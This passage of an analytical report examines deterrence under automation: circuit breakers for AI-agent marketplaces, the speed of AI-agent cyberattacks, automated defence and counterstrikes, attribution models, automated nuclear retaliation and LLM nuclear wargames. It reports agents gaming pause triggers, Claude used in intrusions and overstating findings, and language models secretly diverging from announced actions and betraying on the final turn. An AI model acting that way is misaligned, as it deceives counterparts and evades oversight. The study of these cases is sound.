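The enforced pauses that Hammond and colleagues suggested and the cancellation windows that Reid and colleagues listed would impose similar delays on AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed plan for automatic brakes.

Their plan would monitor a marketplace of agents for warning signs, such as a sudden increase in transactions, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The system would first respond locally, perhaps by charging the agents involved more per transaction or limiting how often they could use a service. In a serious case, it would pause all but essential activity. Someone would then have to work out what had happened before the market could fully resume.

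Starting with local limits makes sense, because stopping everything punishes many agents that did nothing wrong. Requiring a diagnosis before the restart is better than a fixed 15-minute halt, which ends whether or not anyone understands the problem. But if the diagnosis takes days, honest users may lose more from the pause than they would have from the original fault.

The choice of warning signs could also cause trouble. If agents learn that a surge in transactions triggers a pause, they have a reason to finish their business before it starts. This magnet effect would add to the surge that the system measures. A single theft of 100 from one account would not look like a surge, so these pauses are better suited to stopping chain reactions than to catching a careful cheat.

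The main proposal for deposits is ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents on Ethereum that engineers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase published in August 2025. It gives agents a lasting identity and a public record of feedback, and it lets outside checkers repeat an agent's work and back their verdict with a deposit. Whoever builds the checking service sets the size of the deposit and the penalties, so the standard doesn't settle whether q times D would exceed the gain in any given case.

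Checking an AI agent's work is also much harder than comparing two signatures. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a checker who gets a different result hasn't proved that the agent cheated. The method should work better for promises that leave a clear record, such as delivering a file by noon or spending no more than a fixed amount.

Neither the DeepMind paper nor the standard includes an experiment on whether its measures make agents more honest. A good first experiment would adapt the timed prisoner's dilemma that Nishimoto and colleagues ran with language models. An experimenter could stop the clock as soon as one agent cheats, rather than delay every move, and see whether the other agent uses the time to respond.

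## Automated cyber defence and the problem of attribution

A company under cyberattack can seldom make the intruder wait or hand over a deposit, so it has to rely on denial or punishment. Automation helps far more with denial than with punishment, because software can block a suspicious connection within seconds, but identifying the person behind it may take months.

### How fast intruders move

Most current figures on attack speed come from companies that sell security products and benefit if attackers look fast. The most widely quoted come from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked break-ins in which attackers handed much of the work to AI agents. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a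 person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over.

The agents issued commands about 17 times as fast as humans, but they did not necessarily finish 17 times sooner. In one case, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* gives this as one command every 1.4 seconds, but the average was one every 10.5 seconds. A few long waits probably pulled the average well above the median. Another campaign ran to more than 8,000 commands over 12 days. At 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 commands would take about three hours, so the attackers were not issuing commands for most of that time.

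Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion with the same uneven pace. The attackers' software sent 56 requests to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in 141 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion lasted 16 days. No language model makes 56 separate decisions in that time, so ordinary code must have sent the burst.

AWS also runs decoy computers that record what intruders do. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* that one AI agent took 94 actions on a decoy in 12.7 minutes, or one every eight seconds. It tried five ways of moving data out, switching whenever one failed. Attacks aimed at flaws in AI software now reach a new decoy after a median of 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024.

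Simple scripts can be just as quick. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief whose script collected fake cloud credentials from decoys and tried to use them within ten seconds.

The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to a second. Its average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025 and put the time to steal data at 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. But the Manila Bulletin (2026) gives the figure as "as little as 72 minutes", which suggests that it describes fast cases. Unit 42's average for 2024 was two days, according to SC Media.

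In September 2026, Unit 42 described an attacker who used AI agents to break into a company's network and seize its most powerful passwords in under ten hours. It estimated that people would have needed about two weeks. Part of the evidence that AI did the work is the attacker's own statement to Unit 42 during ransom negotiations, according to OODA Loop. Vectra AI, which also sells security products, lists another attack in which people without AI took under 17 hours from first access to the end. The attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on the thirtyfold speed-up that Unit 42's estimate implies.

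### How fast defenders respond

Victims are usually much slower. In the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2024, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days.

Mo Cashman, chief technology officer of the security company Trellix, proposed a far stricter timetable in November 2026. He wants defenders to notice an attack within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours, decide what to do within four hours, and act within four to 72 hours, according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*. The table includes his targets.

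| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A script tries stolen cloud credentials | under 10 seconds |
| An AI agent takes 94 actions on a decoy | 12.7 minutes |
| **Target for noticing an attack** | 15 minutes |
| Criminals reach a second computer (average, 2025) | 29 minutes |
| Intruders steal data (fast cases, 2025) | 72 minutes |
| **Target for understanding the attack** | 2 hours |
| **Target for deciding what to do** | 4 hours |
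| AI agents help take over a company's network | under 10 hours |
| **Target for carrying out the response** | 4 to 72 hours |
| Victims notice an intruder (median, 2024) | 11 days |

Even a defender who met every target would notice the agent on the AWS decoy only after it had finished, and would decide what to do long after a fast thief had taken the data. Cashman said his team can sometimes begin a partial repair within 20 minutes, but only for clients who installed the necessary tools beforehand.

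None of his stages requires the defender to identify the attacker. The defender can therefore contain an intrusion without waiting for attribution, which is usually the longest part of the response lag.

### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks the talk of "machine speed" is mostly marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that attackers have automated their work for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

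At that rate, one infected computer becomes about 130 in a minute. Reaching 75,000, roughly the number Slammer infected, would take 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. In practice, the worm slowed down as it clogged the network. It still spread too fast for any human team to respond in time, and it involved no AI.

Hutchins adds that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. In the time a chatbot takes to answer a simple greeting, he writes, WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers. He also thinks most criminals have little reason to adopt AI when they can buy ready-made tools that work better.

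The evidence supports him on speed, but it less clearly supports his claim that nothing important has changed. Slammer did the same thing to every computer it reached, whereas the newer agents adapt. In one campaign that Faisal summarises, an agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges, one after another. A criminal once had to think about each failure before trying something else. Vectra AI attributes the time saved to removing the pauses between known steps.

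People still direct most of these attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also overstated some findings and invented some passwords, so the attackers had to check its results. In the 2026 campaigns, too, a person gained the first access and chose the targets.

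Hutchins's claim about adoption may not stay true. The same day he published it, Nicole (2026) reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days. That is still very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts that Hutchins estimates a newly connected server may receive in a day.

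The sharpest disagreement is over what defenders should buy. After Anthropic's report, Palo Alto Networks (2025) argued that only AI agents could fight AI agents. Hutchins answers that preventing an attack is better than reacting to it faster, and that none of the defences he recommends requires AI.

The details of the attacks mostly support him. All the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked began with a vulnerable web application. In *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the ten-hour case and found that the attacker had used only known vulnerabilities. Even an expert at Unit 42 says that AI threats are not yet a fundamentally new class of risk and that companies can handle them with existing controls. Fixing the vulnerabilities would have stopped these attacks at any speed. A faster response is still useful against vulnerabilities that are unknown or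 not yet fixed.

### Blocking and patching

A program can respond to an intrusion by blocking a connection, disconnecting a computer, patching the flaw that let the intruder in, or attacking the intruder's machines. The first three are forms of denial, and they can run at machine speed because they change only the defender's own systems.

Response speed matters a great deal when an attack grows by doubling. Against a worm like Slammer, a program that isolates an infected computer after ten seconds allows little more than one doubling, while a person who needs a minute allows seven.

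Blocking programs also make mistakes, but these do fairly little harm. Suppose a program watches 100,000 computers, one of which has an intruder. It catches the intruder 99% of the time, and each day it wrongly flags one healthy computer in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Disconnecting 101 computers for an hour may be worthwhile if it stops a break-in. But if the program attacked somebody after every alarm, about 99% of its attacks would be mistakes.

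Patching takes longer, but AI has made writing the patch much quicker. In August 2025, seven AI systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

A patch doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. Slammer appeared six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft released one for its flaw. Many owners still hadn't installed them. Producing the patches in 45 minutes instead of a week would not have helped those owners.

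If companies install every patch automatically, a faulty one spreads as fast as a good one. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. This is one reason to first limit what an attacker can do with a flaw, which takes little time and is easy to undo, and install the patch later. Companies increasingly do this, according to *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026).

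### Striking back

In 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described a secret programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford. He said the software would look for the start of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic and block it automatically, and that it could also strike back with no person involved. The agency did not comment, and Snowden's account is essentially the only public evidence for the programme.

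Snowden objected that attackers often work through computers in other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might then retaliate against a Russian hospital.

Many attackers routinely use other people's machines. Emotet, a criminal network that police broke up in 2021, had infected 1.6 million computers and used its victims' email accounts to attack their contacts, as Hutchins describes. The apparent attacker in each of those messages was an earlier victim. A program that struck back at the sender would have harmed a second innocent party and left the criminals untouched.

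The thief that hrbrmstr caught hid differently, by running a script on rented Google machines in Tokyo, Singapore, Brussels and the United States and disguising it as the web crawlers of various AI companies. An automatic block would have worked whatever name the script used. A counterstrike against the source would have hit a Google data centre, and one based on the false name would have hit an AI company unconnected to the theft.

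A newer method avoids part of the attribution problem by letting the attacker come to the defender. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven decoys that the security firm NebuSec built to exploit ARTEX, an open-source AI agent for security testing that criminals also use. The decoys were designed to run NebuSec's code inside the agent's own software container when it attacked them. In laboratory tests, six of the decoys succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh succeeded in all eight.

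The decoy can strike back only at an agent that has attacked it, so a false name is less likely to lead it to hit a bystander. But the agent may be running on a hijacked computer, or a professional may be using it for an authorised security test. Running the agent in an isolated, disposable environment, as David recommends, would also limit the damage a counterstrike could do. NebuSec's results show that a counterstrike can be quick and technically reliable, but not that it would reach the right person.

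### A model of uncertain blame

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how uncertainty about the culprit affects the threat of retaliation. The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. The defender sees a signal, which may be "business as usual" or may point towards one of the suspects, and then chooses whom to punish, if anyone.

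The signal can be wrong in three ways, and each has happened:

- **Detection failure.** For over a year, Iran blamed faulty parts and poor engineering, among other causes, for damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to its nuclear centrifuges.
- **False alarm.** In 2018, the US Democratic Party reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. Its own Michigan branch had hired the hackers as a test.
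- **Misidentification.** In 1998, American investigators traced attacks on military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Let the loss from suffering retaliation and the loss from punishing an innocent party both be 1. The defender gets a benefit b, between 0 and 1, from any retaliation, perhaps because it satisfies public anger or builds a reputation. Retaliating is worthwhile only if the probability that the suspect is guilty is at least 1 − b, so a defender with b = 0.25 must be at least 75% sure. An attacker attacks if the gain is larger than the resulting increase in the risk of retaliation.

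In this model, if one country attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every signal and suspects the others less. The others then face a smaller risk of retaliation, so they attack more too. American officials said that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was an easy country to blame because it already had a record of such attacks.

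A defender that always blames the same suspects makes this worse. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every attack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

### When better detection backfires

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence, as it does in an invented example from Baliga and colleagues. Iran is the defender, with b at 0.25, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. Israel's gain from an attack is 1 with 80% probability and 0.5 with 20% probability. Saudi Arabia's gain is either 1 or 0.25, with equal probability.

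At first, Iran misses a third of all attacks. The other two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce an "Israel" signal. A third of Saudi attacks also produce that signal, and the remaining third produce a "Saudi" signal that only Saudi attacks can produce. After an "Israel" signal, Iran can be 76% sure that Israel is guilty, which is just enough for it to retaliate. The risk of retaliation deters both countries when they would gain little from attacking.

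Now Iran improves its sensors and detects Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. If nobody changed their behaviour, the "Saudi" signal would be right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks produce the "Israel" signal, which brings Iran's confidence in that signal below 75% as well, so Iran stops retaliating altogether.

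| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran detects | 67% | 100% |
| "Israel" signals that are right | 76% | 67% |
| "Saudi" signals that are right | 100% | 50% |
| Iran retaliates | after either signal | never |
| Israel attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

Even a pure improvement in evidence can lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only some North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials have more reason to doubt that North Korea is responsible, so they hesitate to retaliate on evidence that used to be enough. In Baliga and colleagues' example, the share of opportunities at which North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third.

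These results don't apply to every improvement. Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender remains equally good at telling the attackers apart. The danger comes from newly detected attacks that are especially hard to attribute.

AI agents may make cyberattacks easier to detect but harder to attribute. According to Faisal's account of the Unit 42 report, the agents left unusual headings and notes about their reasoning in their scripts, which makes it easier to notice that an agent is at work. But they also write new code for each target, so investigators lose the recurring patterns that used to link an attack to a particular group. Nobody has measured whether this has weakened deterrence.

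The company that supplies the AI model can sometimes help attribute an attack. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic could see which accounts were directing Claude and ban them, much as a stock exchange can see which trader placed an order. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running a downloaded model on their own computers.

### A machine that always retaliates

In the example, Iran is vulnerable because its enemies know it prefers not to retaliate when it is unsure. An automatic system would remove this hesitation. Suppose Iran keeps the better sensors but installs a program that strikes Israel after every "Israel" signal and Saudi Arabia after every "Saudi" one. The risks would return to their old levels, as would the attack rates of 80% and 50%. However, 62% of the strikes on Saudi Arabia would be punishment for something Israel did.

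Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains from committing in advance to a retaliation policy, but that it should not always commit to retaliating more. After a very ambiguous attack, the best policy may be to promise less retaliation than the defender would otherwise carry out. A program that retaliates after every alarm would therefore be a poor way to commit.

Attackers also have to know about the commitment for it to deter them. MonsterMind was secret until Snowden disclosed it, so before then it could not have deterred anyone who hadn't heard of it. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) studied a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate, though attackers cannot check the claim. They found that advertising deters attacks in some cases.

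Baliga and colleagues' model does not include time. The defender gets one signal and acts on it, whereas real investigators can keep gathering evidence.

### NotPetya, from breach to sanctions

The NotPetya attack shows how long that work can take. On 27 June 2017, the malicious software spread through a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying the ransom. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

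| Event | Date | Time since NotPetya spread |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers slip hidden access into the accounting program | April 2017 | over two months before |
| NotPetya spreads | 27 June 2017 | none |
| The CIA privately concludes that the GRU was responsible | November 2017 | about five months |
| The GRU attacks the Winter Olympics | 9 February 2018 | seven and a half months |
| Britain and the United States publicly blame Russia | 15 February 2018 | just over seven and a half months |
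| The United States announces sanctions | 15 March 2018 | eight and a half months |
| The United States charges six GRU officers | 19 October 2020 | over three years |

In January 2018, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had attributed the NotPetya cyberattack to Russian military hackers. The CIA had reached that conclusion about three months before governments publicly accused Russia. Faster forensic software could not have shortened that delay, because by then governments were deciding what to do.

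The Olympic attack came six days before the accusation over NotPetya, so the GRU struck again before it had faced any public penalty for the earlier attack. In the 2020 charges, American prosecutors attributed both attacks to the same GRU unit.

Still, the delay probably weakened the threat less than the mildness of the sanctions did. If a state discounts the future at 10% a year, a punishment that arrives after eight and a half months deters about 93% as much as an immediate one. The sanctions were mild because the United States had already sanctioned the GRU in 2016. In October 2019, after both the accusation and the sanctions, the GRU attacked thousands of websites in Georgia.

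The same delay would remove almost all of the threat of retaliation for a criminal who expects to change identities within a month or so. Neither calculation changes much if AI cuts the break-in from two weeks to ten hours, because the victim's response still takes months.

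## Automated retaliation between states

A state that takes months to answer an attack could respond faster by letting a machine retaliate. The idea of automating nuclear retaliation dates from the Cold War. A missile launched from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15 minutes. A leader who could lose both the country's weapons and the ability to order their use in that time has a reason to automate the order. But a machine that fires at the first sign of attack will also fire in response to a false alarm.

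### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two states that both want peace may still go to war if each expects the other to strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) compared them to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small risk of attack, even when both are rational.

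A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose each of two states has a 2% chance of attacking regardless of what the other does. A leader who waits loses 100 if the other side attacks. A leader who strikes first also suffers a loss, because the enemy will retaliate with its surviving weapons. Each leader privately estimates that loss at between 0 and 200, with every figure equally likely, and strikes if the estimate is less than 100 times the probability that the other side will attack.

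When the chance of attack starts at 2%, striking looks worthwhile to the 1% of leaders who put their loss from striking below 2. Their fear raises the chance of attack to almost 3%, which alarms a few more leaders, and so on until the chance settles at 3.9%. The table shows what happens if a first strike becomes more effective, so that the highest possible loss from striking falls.

| Highest possible cost of striking first | Chance of attack after the fears compound |
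|---|---|
| 200 | 3.9% |
| 150 | 5.8% |
| 125 | 9.3% |
| 110 | 18% |
| 100 | 100% |

The original 2% is the same in every row. In the last row, no leader thinks striking first would be worse than being struck, so nothing stops the fears from growing.

Shorter warning times move states down this table, because fewer of the victim's weapons escape a first strike. Shorter warnings also leave less time to check an alarm. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) points out that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. For a given budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

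Suppose that in a tense week there is a 5% chance of a real attack. The sensors detect 99% of real attacks and have a 2% chance of giving a false alarm when there is no attack. An alarm is then about 72% likely to be real. A second, independent set of sensors is right 99% of the time but takes ten minutes. If it finds nothing, the chance of a real attack falls below 3%, and if it confirms the alarm, the chance rises above 99%. A leader who has five minutes to respond instead of 15 must decide before the second result arrives, when the chance of a real attack is still about 72%.

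In a calm week, when the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000, the same first alarm would be real only about once in 2,000 times. A machine with a fixed rule to fire on an alarm would almost always be wrong to fire.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, and investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

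Petrov later said he would have expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Radar operators also told him they saw nothing, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at 50-50.

Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have noticed that the radar had detected no missiles. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have used nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, and much of the detail supporting the opposing view comes from Petrov's own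 recollections.

The false alarm is well documented and shows why removing the duty officer would be dangerous. But keeping the officer may not be enough. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position will defer to an AI system that is usually right. He cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An AI warning system would also have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

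### Perimeter

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand, to retaliate if an American strike killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, Perimeter would have tried to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets to send them the order.

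Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In some, a few officers in a deep bunker had to take the last step. The United States also automated part of this process, but a person had to activate its system before it could send launch orders to commanders.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Nicholas Thompson argued in Wired in 2009 that it let a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning switch it on and wait, knowing that the country could still retaliate if the attack was real. By most accounts, it also checked for signs of nuclear explosions. Automatic retaliation can be safer when it is slower, since a machine that fired on satellite warnings alone would have fired during the false alarm of 26 September 1983, while one that waited for explosions on Soviet soil would not have.

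The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so, like MonsterMind, it could not deter anyone who did not know it existed. A publicly known system might make a threat more believable. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, mentions survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. A leader whose country is already in ruins might see no point in killing millions more, but a machine would retaliate anyway, and it would do the same after a false alarm.

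### Weapons that can wait

A state does not need to retaliate quickly if its weapons can survive the first attack and still be used to strike back, which strategists call second-strike capability. In 1960, an introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

For a state that discounts the future at 10% a year, a punishment that arrives a week late deters about 99.8% as much as an immediate one. Losing its weapons during that week would weaken deterrence far more. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and thinks it needs 40 to deter its rival. If a first strike would leave only 20, the country is tempted to fire everything as soon as an alarm sounds. If it keeps 60 on submarines that the rival cannot find, it can wait for proof that the attack is real before it retaliates.

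The rival is safer too, because it no longer has to fear that a false alarm will trigger an attack. In the earlier table, a secure second strike means that striking first leaves the attacker worse off, so each side's fear adds less to the other's.

To retaliate, a state needs more than weapons that survive an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Wohlstetter wrote in the late 1950s, lists the other obstacles: someone has to make and communicate the decision to retaliate, and the weapons have to get through any defences and reach their targets. Perimeter was meant to solve the communication problem. Britain, which has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times since 1969, uses letters instead. Each new prime minister writes sealed instructions for the submarines' commanders to open if an attack destroys the government. The prime minister makes the decision in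 advance, with plenty of time to think, and a commander carries it out.

### Who will hand decisions to machines

Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. They would gain little from responding faster and would risk a malfunction. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes has more reason to take that risk.

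Horowitz's main examples are the United States and Russia. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI in charge of core nuclear tasks. In 2016, the general in charge of the US Air Force's bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, and in a 2022 policy review, the government promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also be tempted to automate because they see themselves as vulnerable.

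These examples are consistent with the argument but do not test it, and Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim. Russia is a difficult case for the argument because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including submarines and mobile missiles. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its weaker conventional forces, which is a different reason from doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and the United States differ in this respect too, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

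AI could also weaken the confidence his argument depends on. Drones might track mobile missile launchers continuously, and networks of sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow seas. A state that expected its rival to find its weapons might automate its response or strike first.

Finding a weapon is still much easier than destroying every weapon at once. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in any direction, which puts it somewhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight. Assuming the outcomes are independent, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 40 launchers would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A 90% chance of destroying them all would require 99.7% reliability against each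 one.

AI can also give people more time. If software recognises a launch in one minute instead of five, leaders gain four minutes to look for a second source of evidence. The plans they made beforehand determine whether they use those minutes to think or to launch sooner. Horowitz warns that a fast conventional war could push states towards launching on warning, or towards letting commanders launch without asking for approval, because leaders may fear losing before they can decide.

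### A wargame with autonomous weapons

For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict. Players signaled how committed they were by giving their autonomous systems more or less freedom.

In a RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Using autonomy to signal resolve is hazardous because the chosen setting also changes what the machine will do. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the other side's signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

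The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because destroying a crewed ship kills people, and their country will want to respond. But replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

RAND calls the study exploratory. It was one wargame, and the human players knew that nobody would die. It can show one way fast machines might start a fight that nobody wanted, but not how often that would happen or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower weapons.

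### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the software imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the replacement was visible only to the model that had made the choice.

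The table shows how often each model reached various levels of escalation.

| Model | At least tactical nuclear use | At least a threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose it deliberately once.

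Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Two copies of Claude that considered each other's threats highly credible reached nuclear use by turn four, and their game ended by turn seven. This challenges the idea that a more credible threat, such as one backed by a machine, always makes conflict less likely.

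GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its games, including those against itself. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached that level every time. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the last. This resembles both the last-round cheating that theory predicts and the "last-mile betrayal" described near the start. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

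Both sides moved at the same time, so these games don't test the effect of a speed advantage. They also had no human players for comparison, and every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), a larger study, found much more restraint. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. It varied which country the model was advising and how the danger was described, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

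Repetition may explain part of the difference from Payne's results. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. A player with that chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would use nuclear weapons at least once in 26% of games. That is still far below what Payne found, so an opponent who retaliates, or the way he set up the contest, probably mattered too.

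The models' inconsistency may be a bigger obstacle to automated retaliation than their aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A threat deters only if the other side can predict the response, and an adversary could not predict whether such a machine would threaten nuclear war or do nothing.

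Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee safety. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with the models', and their multiple-choice questions left out steps such as asking for more information, which a leader might most need when an alarm is doubtful.

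### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The threat of retaliation works only if the victim would still be able to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would lose this ability if a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and used it to dominate them. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to succeeding before it does. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The methods range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

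Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this is preemption, so it doesn't require a second strike or knowing who carried out the sabotage. A state can fear losing its data centre without knowing who would attack it. In this report's terms, such preemption is mostly deterrence by denial, because it stops the project from succeeding.

Preemption depends on discovering the project in time. Suppose a state's spies take 60 days on average to discover a decisive project, with the same chance of finding it each day, and the state then needs 30 days to decide and act. If the project takes 180 days to succeed, the state has a 92% chance of stopping it. That chance falls to 22% if the project takes 45 days, and to zero if it takes two weeks.

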